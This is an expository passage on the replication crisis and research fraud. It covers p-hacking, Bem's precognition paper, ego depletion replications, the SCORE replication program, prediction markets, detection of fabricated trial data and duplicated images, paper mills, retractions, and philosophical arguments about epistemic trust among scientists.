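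Checking the results before deciding whether to collect more data makes false positives more likely. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after every addition and gives up at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. Researchers tended to think this practice was harmless, and in one survey, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to doing it.

To show that this works with real people, the three ran an experiment whose conclusion could not be true. They reported that 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the three found that the students who heard the Beatles were younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = .040).

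The researchers then published a full account of the study. It had included 34 students and a third song, "Hot Potato", which the first account left out. The students had also answered questions about their mothers' ages, their politics, Canadian quarterbacks and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner, and the researchers could have adjusted for any of these answers. They had checked the results after roughly every ten students and had not decided in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was far from significant (p = .33). The first account contained no false statements and met the reporting standards of the time.

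Readers of such a paper can inspect the statistical analyses it reports but must trust that the researchers tried no others. Most researchers who broke that trust did not feel dishonest. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they and many colleagues had readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to reach significance. People thought this was wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", until the simulations showed how much damage it did. Stapel's honest co-authors told the committees investigating him much the same.

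In 2011, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn proposed that authors say how they chose their sample size and list every measure, condition and exclusion. They admitted that this would not stop deliberate fraud or reveal entire unpublished experiments. They now prefer preregistration, in which researchers record their planned analyses before collecting any data, because readers can check the plan against the paper.

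Researchers cited even this advice selectively. Simmons and colleagues found 23 articles in three leading journals that cited their recommendations on disclosure, but only four cited all of them. The articles most often cited the recommendation to have at least 20 people per group, which Simmons and colleagues had come to regret. A study with 20 people per group can't reliably detect that men are heavier than women.

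### Bem's evidence for precognition

Daryl Bem, a distinguished social psychologist at Cornell University, helped start this debate with *Feeling the Future* (2011), published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's most respected journals. The paper reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on whether future events can influence people in the present. Bem tested familiar psychological effects with the order of events reversed.

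In the first experiment in Daryl Bem's 2011 paper "Feeling the Future", 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the guess. By chance, the students would be right half the time. They were right about that often for most kinds of picture, but 53.1% of the time for erotic ones. That was 828 correct guesses out of 1,560, or 48 more than chance would predict, about one extra for every two students. In another experiment, students took a memory test and then practised half of the words. On the test, they had remembered slightly more of the words they would later practise.

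Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect size was d = 0.22, where d is the difference a treatment makes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. This effect was small but typical of many accepted findings in psychology.

Carey (2011), in *Journal's Paper on ESP Expected to Prompt Outrage*, reports that all four reviewers of a paper on ESP decided it met the journal's standards, although nobody could explain the results. The reviewers were social psychologists who would have known whose work they were reading, and none was a leading statistician. Laura King, an editor at the journal, said the problem was that the paper "was treated like any other".

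Bem kept his experiments short and used the simplest standard tests because, in his experience, unfamiliar statistics made readers trust psychic research less. For a doubtful audience, he wrote, "simplicity and familiarity become essential tools of persuasion". This is good advice for any scientist with a surprising result. Using standard methods also meant that reviewers who rejected them would have had to explain why they accepted the same methods from everyone else.

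An attentive reviewer could have found some of the flexibility in the paper itself. In the first experiment, 40 students saw erotic, negative and neutral pictures, while the other 60 saw a different mix with more erotic ones. Bem also used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With the more usual two-tailed tests, six of the nine experiments, rather than eight, would have been significant.

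Bem was fairly open about what he had left out. He mentioned an unsuccessful small experiment and several personality traits that had failed to predict psychic ability, and he often reported more than one analysis of the same data. He also wrote that, like most experiments in social psychology, his had required extensive pilot testing, in which researchers try and discard many procedures. Readers can't tell how much that mattered, but it could have mattered a great deal. If no effect exists, the chance of at least eight significant results in nine experiments is about one in 3 billion when each has a 5% false-positive rate, but about 8% when each has the 60.7% rate from the simulations.

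Other critics thought reviewers should have demanded stronger evidence because the claim was so improbable. If a reader puts the odds against precognition at a million to one, and Bem's data shift those odds by a factor of 1,000, they are still 1,000 to one against. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues argued along these lines in the same issue and reanalysed the data with Bayesian statistics, which measure how far evidence should shift a belief. Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that the reanalysis assumed psychic effects would be implausibly large if they existed, and that the data looked much stronger under a more realistic assumption. They may be right about the method, but a reader who started at a million to one would still think precognition unlikely.

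Several groups soon tried to replicate the results and failed. Stuart Ritchie and colleagues sent the journal three failed replications of the last experiment, but it rejected them because it did not publish replications. Another journal published them in 2012.

In one of the strongest later tests, *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the curtain experiment in ten laboratories. They first agreed the design with 29 experts, of whom 15 accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 did not. Bem also took part in the consultation. The team fixed the analysis in advance and sent each guess straight to a public database, so nobody could quietly drop a bad session. The plan required at least 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures, 24 times as many as Bem had. Participants were right 49.89% of the time. With that many guesses, chance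 alone would typically shift the success rate by about a quarter of a percentage point from 50%.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, followed a similar procedure in three studies with 26,483 participants. In the first, people did slightly worse than chance. The researchers predicted the same result for the second study and found it (49.65%, p = .013). The effect disappeared in the third and largest study, where the success rate was 50.07%. If they had stopped after the second study, they could have announced a new psychic effect that had passed a preregistered test. They think a false positive is the more plausible explanation.

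Before these replications, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) had pooled 14 experiments like Bem's first one and found a clear positive effect. Kekecs and colleagues point out that if precognition doesn't exist, ordinary research and publication habits can fill a field with positive findings, and pooling them won't remove the bias.

### Ego depletion

Most psychologists already disbelieved Bem's claim. Ego depletion was much more plausible, and they taught it for years. The theory holds that willpower is a limited resource, so people who have just used some will do worse on the next task that needs it.

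Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Ego Depletion* (1998). They put hungry students in a room that smelled of fresh chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits and chocolates, while others had to eat only radishes. The students then tried to solve a puzzle, not knowing that it had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes, the chocolate eaters after about 19, and a third group, who got no food, after about 21. The experiment had 67 participants in total.

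Many other researchers reported similar results with different tasks. *Ego Depletion and the Strength Model of Self-Control* (Hagger et al., 2010) combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.62, which means the average rested person would do better than 73% of depleted people.

Small studies can produce such an average even when there is no real effect. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference is significant only if d is at least 0.64. If journals print only the significant results in the expected direction, every published study of that size will show an effect of 0.64 or more, whatever the true effect is. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough (2014) reanalysed Hagger's collection and found signs that many negative results were missing. After correcting for this, they could not rule out an effect of zero.

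Hagger then helped lead a direct test, *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), in which 23 laboratories gave 2,141 people the same computer tasks. One group pressed a key whenever a word on the screen contained the letter "e". The other group did the same but had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel or one letter away from one. Both groups then did a task that required them to ignore distracting numbers. The effect was d = 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), which is compatible with no effect and rules out anything close to 0.62.

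Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs objected that the letter task was a poor test. They argued that participants needed to form a habit before using willpower to override it, and that the computer version skipped the first step. This was a reasonable complaint about one procedure, but their theory had supposedly worked with almost any demanding task.

Vohs and colleagues (2021) reported a larger test in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures, with 3,531 participants in all. The effect was d = 0.06 and not significant. When the researchers included participants they had planned to exclude, it rose to 0.08 and became significant.

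Junhua Dang and colleagues (2021) did find a significant effect in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people, using a different pair of tasks, but it was small (d = 0.10). Ego depletion may therefore exist in a weak form, but the original literature would still be badly wrong about its size. A study needs about 42 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, and about 4,400 per group for an effect of 0.06. Hardly any of the early experiments were large enough to reliably detect an effect as small as the later ones suggest, yet nearly all the published ones reported success.

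### Replications on a large scale

Bem's paper and ego depletion attracted attention because they were striking, so they can't show how common such failures are. To estimate that, researchers had to replicate papers chosen more systematically. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, published replications of 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. The replications matched the original results 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A similar project in cancer biology repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up. That team had hoped to repeat 193 experiments but could not get enough detail, materials or help from the original laboratories for most of them.

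The broadest evidence now comes from SCORE, a program funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's tests of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The papers dated from 2009 to 2018 and covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. For some replications the teams collected new data, and for others they used existing datasets that the original researchers had not analysed.

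Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate falls to 49.3% when each paper counts equally. The margins of error are about six percentage points.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Its square gives the share of variation in one thing that another accounts for, so the typical finding accounted for about 6% of the differences between people in the original studies and about 1% in the replications. An effect that small may matter little in practice even if it is real.

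The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data and testing whether the combined result is significant. This test is lenient because the pooled data include the original data. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error.

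A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the original correlation was 0.25 and a replication with 1,000 people finds 0.10, with a margin of error from about 0.04 to 0.16. The new result is statistically significant, so the effect probably exists, but the original estimate is far too high. The middle of the range of success rates is a better guide to whether an effect exists at all, and the lower part is a better guide to whether its reported size is reliable.

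The SCORE results give little reason to single out psychology, the field with the worst reputation for failed replications. Psychology's replication rate was 49.0%, compared with 42.5% in economics, 47.2% in business, 51.1% in sociology, 52.0% in political science and 63.1% in education. Education had only 13 papers, and chance could easily account for all the differences between fields.

The sample was not perfectly representative. The researchers chose papers at random but could replicate only those for which they had the money, the data and a willing team. They also limited themselves to positive findings in fairly prominent journals. Leaving out other findings excluded relatively little, since 89.6% of the results that bore on the claims in 200 of the papers were significant.

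The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes two companion studies that examined the original data. In one, researchers tried to repeat the original calculations in 600 papers but could get the data for only 24%. Among the 143 papers they could test, they reproduced the numbers at least approximately for 74% and exactly for 54%. Where the authors had shared both data and code, these rates rose to 91% and 77%.

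In the other study, at least five independent analysts examined the data behind each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. About 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. None of these analysts needed a positive result, so their disagreements give some idea of how much freedom the original researchers had to reach one through their choice of methods.

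Some of these problems may have eased since the papers came out. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that the share of sampled journals requiring authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

### Whether a failed replication refutes the original

Tyner and colleagues stress that a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The second study may have failed because of bad luck or mistakes, or because conditions had changed in a way that matters. If an American study from 2009 used President Obama as an example, a later team must choose between Obama and the current president, and neither choice recreates the original experiment.

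A replication can fail by chance or because the experimenters made mistakes, so one failure is not enough to condemn a paper. These explanations are much less convincing when about half the papers tested fail. Chance should have played only a small part, because the typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% probability of detecting the original effect if the reported size was right. Experimenters' mistakes can't explain most of the failures either, because replications that used existing data, and so required no new experiment, succeeded about as often (51.4% of papers) as those that collected new data (47.8%).

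Changed conditions should make some effects stronger as well as others weaker, but 80% of the papers had smaller effects the second time. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, because researchers and journals favor results that happened to come out large.

One SCORE result favours the defenders of the original studies. In 9.7% of papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. If the effects didn't exist, chance would produce such reversals only about 2.5% of the time. Some of these effects may vary from one setting to another, so that both studies were right about the people they tested. Even then, the original authors claimed too much if they presented the effect as general.

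Researchers can more credibly blame a failed replication on changed conditions if they raised the concern before seeing the new results. Bem warned in his paper that the experiments with erotic pictures might be hard to repeat with people unlike his students. But he and other believers helped design the later test, so it was difficult to blame its failure on the design. Vohs's second test of ego depletion was valuable for a similar reason.

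A false finding can still replicate, since both studies may share the same flaw. Dozens of French scientists reported confirming Blondlot's N-rays by watching the same kind of faint spark.

### Whether experts could have told in advance

If specialists can predict which findings will fail, reviewers could in principle have stopped many of them. Researchers have tested whether specialists can do this by using prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates. A price of 70 cents for a contract worth a dollar means the traders collectively put the chance of replication at 70%.

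Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four prediction-market projects and found that the markets had correctly predicted the outcomes of 76 of 104 replications (73%). However, the traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points on average. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with classic studies in social psychology and decision-making. The market expected 70% to replicate, but 57% did. Prices were only moderately correlated with the outcomes (0.43).

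Predicting which findings will replicate may not take much expertise, since some false findings evidently sound false even to laypeople. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* reports that 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were told how strong the original evidence was.

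SCORE tested human forecasts on a much larger scale, collecting predictions about 3,000 papers. One team ran markets and surveys, while the other had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications and reports typical accuracy of 73% for the markets and 68% for the groups. The Center for Open Science reports 76% and 78%, based on each method's best-performing measure. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications.

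Forecasts with 73% accuracy are clearly better than guessing, but journals that used them to screen findings would still make many mistakes. If half of 100 findings would replicate and the errors fell evenly, journals would reject 13 or 14 good findings and publish as many bad ones. The forecasters also had an easier job than reviewers. They were told which claim mattered and asked directly whether it would hold up, and the researchers then combined many people's answers.

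Machines did worse in SCORE. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, none of its three AI systems could separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. The designers had built the systems to predict what human experts would say, and they did even that only roughly. Earlier work had looked promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) had trained statistical models that were right about 70% of the time.

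Newer systems have improved on this. The Center for Open Science launched a public contest in 2025 and scored the entries by the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round. In the second, the best model from each of the 15 teams beat it, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

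The third round used 41 studies of health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline. Even so, the Center for Open Science found that 61% of the claims the models rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. The models could therefore help researchers decide which papers to check first, but they overestimated how likely the highest-rated claims were to replicate.

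In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. This could explain why journals publish so many weak findings even if experts can often identify them. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy looked at about 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

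The first of these findings is less secure than the second. The sample was small, the gap was largest among the papers from *Nature* and *Science*, and a few very famous failures can raise an average substantially. Wu Youyou and colleagues (2023) estimated the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers and found no relationship with how often other researchers cited them, though they relied on machine-learning predictions instead of replications. Citation counts also don't show what the reviewers were thinking. A surprising claim may attract more readers and also be less likely to be true, even if reviewers hold every paper to the same standard.

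The claim that researchers keep citing failed findings has better support. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel tracked citations of 98 of the papers from the 2015 psychology project. A failed replication reduced a paper's later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the difference could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication.

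## Searches of the published record for undetected fabrication

Some researchers have searched hundreds or thousands of papers for direct signs of fabrication, such as copied numbers and reused photographs. These searches are useful because the famous frauds are only the ones that somebody caught, and a failed replication seldom shows whether anyone invented data. The resulting counts can be too low, because careful fabricators leave few such signs, or too high, because honest researchers sometimes leave them through carelessness.

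### Patient records behind clinical trials

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020, and reported the results in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020). He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, and in six (2%) of the 373 for which he had only the manuscript and supporting documents. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data would have led to its retraction. By his count, 26% of the trials with spreadsheets were zombies, compared with 1% of the rest.

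A manuscript gives a checker very little data. A typical one reported about five measurements taken before treatment, such as age and weight, as an average and a spread for each group. Random assignment should make the averages differ slightly, so groups that are too alike or too different are suspicious. Carlisle calculated how surprising each set of averages was, but 84% of the trials in which he found false data passed this test.

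A typical spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, looked for sequences that recurred further down a column, examined the digits after the decimal point and recalculated the published averages. He could rarely tell whether a single number was true, but he could see patterns that would not occur in data from real patients. In one spreadsheet of 536 patients, he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, which made copied blocks obvious.

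He identified one zombie trial without a spreadsheet by noticing that all 32 patient counts he checked were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4 billion. Copying the records of 50 patients to make 100 would make every count even.

The 44% and the 2% are not strictly comparable, because the two sets of trials were selected differently. For the first two years, Carlisle asked for records only when something looked wrong, such as a copied table or an author with a history of false data. From early 2019, the journal asked for them as soon as a trial arrived from any of the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, Egypt and Japan.

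A fairer comparison includes all the trials submitted before and after the policy change. Before March 2019 he had records for 5% of trials and found false data in 12 of 314 (4%). Afterwards he had records for 65% and found false data in 61 of 212 (29%). Among Chinese trials, the figure rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Authors are unlikely to have become so much less honest in a few months. At the later rate, about 90 of the first 314 trials would have contained false data, so he probably missed most of them.

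These figures depend on the judgement of one man, Carlisle, who knew who the authors were and admits that he may have been biased against trials from China and Egypt. He also counted wrong calculations as "false" data, and the journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be honest mistakes. He suggests that journals should plan for odds of 1 to 3 that a submission is fatally flawed. That is probably too high for trials in general, because it comes from the trials whose records he had requested. He judged 17% of all 212 later trials to be zombies, though he had no records for 75 of them.

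He also missed some false data even when he had the records. He did not notice repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the fourth revision of the paper, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Other journals later published 21 of the trials in which he had found false data. Confidentiality rules prevented him from warning those journals.

Carlisle had earlier checked 5,087 published trials using only their summary data. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that about 80 (1.6%) raised concern. That low figure is close to the 2% he later found without patient records, so it probably reflects how little anyone can detect from summary data, which is all most referees have.

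### Duplicated images

Readers can examine the photographs in a paper even if they didn't see the experiment. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, screened 20,621 papers from 40 journals. All the papers mentioned Western blots, a laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands. In 782 of them (3.8%), the same image, or part of it, appeared as the result of different experiments.

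Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist then at Stanford, looked through every paper by eye. If something in a figure looked familiar, she adjusted the colours in her computer's ordinary image viewer to bring out the details. Her two co-authors then examined the figure independently, and the team counted a paper only if all three agreed, which they did about 90% of the time.

A duplicated image doesn't prove fraud. In 29% of the problem papers, somebody had used an image twice unchanged, which can happen by pasting in the wrong file. In 46%, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed, and in 25% somebody had altered the image itself, for example by copying a band from one part of a blot to another. Repositioning or altering an image takes some effort, so these duplications are more likely to be deliberate. Papers with altered images made up nearly 1% of the whole sample, while journals had retracted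 only 0.017% of the articles in PubMed at the time.

Bik's method would have missed Schön's duplicated curves because they were line graphs and because they appeared in separate papers. It would also miss a photograph of a real but irrelevant sample if the fabricator used it only once. More co-authors did not seem to help, since papers with duplicated images had about as many authors as papers without them.

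The rate varied from 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. The *Journal of Cell Biology* inspected images before publication, which probably kept out some bad papers, though their authors may have sent them elsewhere. Other publishers have since adopted software to check images, as *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes.

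Later searches of narrower fields have often found more. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports problems in 40% of animal studies of one type of brain haemorrhage and lists rates from 4% to over 25% in other samples. The rates vary partly because researchers count different things. An earlier study found duplicated images in 24% of papers from three cancer journals, while Bik and colleagues found them in 6.8% of papers from the same journals, partly because they didn't count cases where authors showed the same experiment twice.

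### What many readers find together

Graham Cole, a heart researcher at Imperial College London (not the Geoff Cole who re-examined the hoax papers), tested how much one reader is likely to notice. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 people a published report on a stem cell treatment for heart failure and asked them to search its tables and figures for discrepancies, meaning statements that cannot both be true.

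The report contained 39 discrepancies. One table listed 18.1% of 200 patients as having a certain problem, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. In another, a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, but the table gave the change as −29.3 instead of −7.

On average, readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% found none. The best reader found 26. Half of the readers were medical students, but a typical reader among the rest also found none. Reviewers in the planted-error tests found more, about 30% of the major errors, but they were experienced referees looking at faults of design as well as arithmetic.

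The readers did far better as a group than individually. The researchers had already studied the report at length and knew of 37 discrepancies, and the readers found two more. Some discrepancies were much harder to spot than others, and none of the 260 readers noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4. If each reader had the same 4.7% chance of spotting any discrepancy, two readers working separately would find about 9% of them between them, and it would take 48 readers to find 90%.

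Even experienced readers notice different discrepancies in the same report. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015), three members of Cole's team read 100 trial reports, half of them retracted, without knowing which ones. Of the 479 discrepancies that the team eventually agreed on, 62% were spotted by only one of the three readers. Times Higher Education's *Mistakes found in paper that identified retraction-error link* (2015) reports that a reader found three mistakes in Cole's paper almost as soon as it came out.

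The team found discrepancies in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others, so discrepancies are a reason to ask for the data but poor evidence of fraud. A rule that flagged any report with three or more discrepancies would have caught 70% of the retracted reports and wrongly flagged 34% of the rest. If 10 out of 1,000 trial reports deserved retraction, the rule would catch seven of them and wrongly flag 337 others. It would also miss well-made fabrications, since four of the reports retracted for misconduct contained no discrepancies.

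Readers need a place to pool what they notice. Critics had told the journal about many of the discrepancies in the stem cell report, but the journal did not tell its readers. Readers can comment on published papers on the website PubPeer without a journal's permission.

### Paper mills and the editors who accept their papers

Fabricators like Stapel worked alone, but paper mills produce fake or low-quality papers in bulk and sell authorship of them. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues looked for traces of these businesses in PubPeer comments, retraction records and specialists' lists of suspect papers.

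They first mapped 2,213 articles that shared images with other articles, a kind of duplication Bik's search could not detect. These articles tended to appear around the same time and with the same publishers as the ones they shared images with, as they would if a paper mill had produced them in batches from the same stock of images. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213.

The number of suspected paper mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all scientific articles. Growth that fast can't last long, and some of it may come from investigators looking harder. But most specialists think the great majority of mill papers remain undetected. Journals had retracted 28.7% of nearly 30,000 suspected mill papers, and Richardson and colleagues expect only about a quarter of all suspected mill papers will ever be retracted.

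Some editors accepted far more of these papers than chance could explain. *PLOS ONE*, a large general journal, names the editor who handled each article, so the researchers could compare each editor's retractions with the number expected for the years that editor worked. They made the same comparison for articles with PubPeer comments, and also looked for authors whose papers repeatedly went to the editors they had flagged. These checks identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted.

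This concentration is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose many of these editors for their high retraction rates. The links between the editors are better evidence of coordination. One group of editors, active from 2020 to 2023 and based in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. *PLOS ONE* has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted, with almost identical notices citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether such groups worked for commercial mills or were doing each other favours.

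Brokers connect the sellers of papers with journals that will print them. The researchers followed one business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), through archived copies of its website, which listed journals where it could guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When Scopus, a major index of journals, dropped some of them for poor standards or other reasons, ARDA replaced them. Many articles in these journals were unrelated to the journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care.

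Other researchers are trying to find mill papers automatically. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers and used to search 25 years of cancer research for similar ones. QUT (2026), the Australian university where one of the researchers works, stresses that a match does not prove fraud and that specialists should check each paper. Honest authors may also write formulaic abstracts.

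A paper's references also help predict whether it will be retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, examined 10.5 million biomedical papers using only what was known in January 2024, then checked which ones journals had retracted by October 2026. Journals retracted 0.27% of the papers that cited one retracted article, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had roughly three times the odds of retraction. But journals retracted only nine of the 1,000 papers that ranked highest on this measure. The other 991 are not necessarily sound, since nobody may have investigated them yet. Of all the retracted papers, 84% had cited no retracted work.

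### Retraction delays and later citations

Journals are retracting many more mill papers than they used to. Mohasel Arjomandi counts 246 in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, a record year with 13,210 retractions of all kinds. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found that the median time from publication to retraction varied by publisher, from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 4.3 years at PLoS, which publishes *PLOS ONE*. At Elsevier and Springer Nature, the two largest of the ten, it was between one and a half and two years.

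A short delay before retraction does not always indicate good practice. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions were of conference papers, and most of its notices gave little or no explanation. A long delay may mean that a publisher is slow or has gone back to investigate old papers. Retraction rates are just as hard to interpret. Hindawi retracted 320 of every 10,000 articles and Elsevier about four, but Hindawi's figure comes largely from mass investigations of paper mills after another publisher, Wiley, bought Hindawi.

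Retraction seems to reduce citations. Mohasel Arjomandi compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the year after retraction, and 0.47 times as many in the year after that. Failed replications in psychology had a much smaller effect on citations.

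Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes a smaller study, a 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd and colleagues about 172 trial reports by one nutrition researcher. Citations to the reports rose and fell in much the same way whether or not journals had issued a retraction or warning. Only 23 of the reports had been retracted, so the study is weaker evidence about retractions than about warnings in general. Journals issued these notices an average of five years after publication, when citations were already at or near their peak.

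Many authors who cite a retracted paper may not know it was retracted. An earlier study that Mohasel Arjomandi cites examined passages in biomedical articles that referred to already retracted papers, and only 5.4% of those passages mentioned the retraction.

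## Models of trust and of how false claims become established

Most of the people deceived by false work had relied on something they hadn't checked. Philosophers have argued that researchers have little choice but to rely on unchecked work, and that doing so is usually sensible. Simple arithmetic shows that whether it is sensible in a given field depends on how much false work there is. Other researchers have modeled mathematically how a false claim becomes accepted and how bad methods spread among honest scientists.

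### Why experts rely on each other

The philosopher John Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with laypeople. A patient has no evidence that a drug works but may have good reasons to think that a doctor has such evidence. Hardwig considers the patient's belief rational, even if the patient could never understand the evidence. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so he concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

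Experts often have to rely on others in their own field, as patients rely on doctors. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and another 50 collecting data. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the team as a whole knows what the paper reports. Philosophers often cite his 1991 paper on the subject for the argument that scientists who divide up their work have to trust one another.

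Hardwig was too optimistic about dishonest experts. He thought bias and bad faith mattered less among peers because peers can test an argument instead of just accepting it, so "they will be found out". This fits badly with his own point that experts are mostly laypeople about each other's work, and with the cases of Schön and Stapel, who fabricated data for years while working among peers.

*Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) replies that scientists can rely on colleagues without trusting them. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, whereas relying on it means assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on a batter in this way, even though the batter will miss more often than he hits. A scientist could likewise act on a colleague's result while suspending judgement about whether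 it is right.

This is good advice for honest mistakes, but it helps less with fraud, because a fabricator isn't trying to report what the evidence supports. Machery responds that people should rely only on colleagues who show genuine signs of competence and good intentions, but signs that a fabricator can't imitate are hard to find. He quotes a senior scientist whose postdoc had been making up data. She had taken his exciting early results as a sign of reliability and stopped looking at his original data.

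### Whether the deceived were at fault

Levy argues that people who fall for academic hoaxes have usually behaved responsibly. He discusses the "grievance studies" papers and a 2020 case from Twitter, in which the neuroscientist BethAnn McLaughlin announced that an anonymous anthropology professor had died of COVID-19. McLaughlin soon had to admit that she had invented the professor. Some of those deceived blamed themselves for missing clues, such as the professor's requests for donations through McLaughlin's account, though a real professor who wanted to stay anonymous might well have used a friend's account.

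Levy objects to deliberate suspicion, but not to the watching for signs of deception that everyone does without thinking. He argues that evidence about honesty is usually ambiguous, so people who look for signs of fraud will find them in honest work too. He doubts that anyone can choose to become only slightly more suspicious. Since most authors are honest, most of the extra suspicion would fall on honest people, especially those with surprising or controversial claims. He also worries that it would make things worse for members of groups whom others already tend to disbelieve.

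Like Fish's defence of *Social Text*, this excuses reviewers who believed invented observations, but not those who accepted a bad argument.

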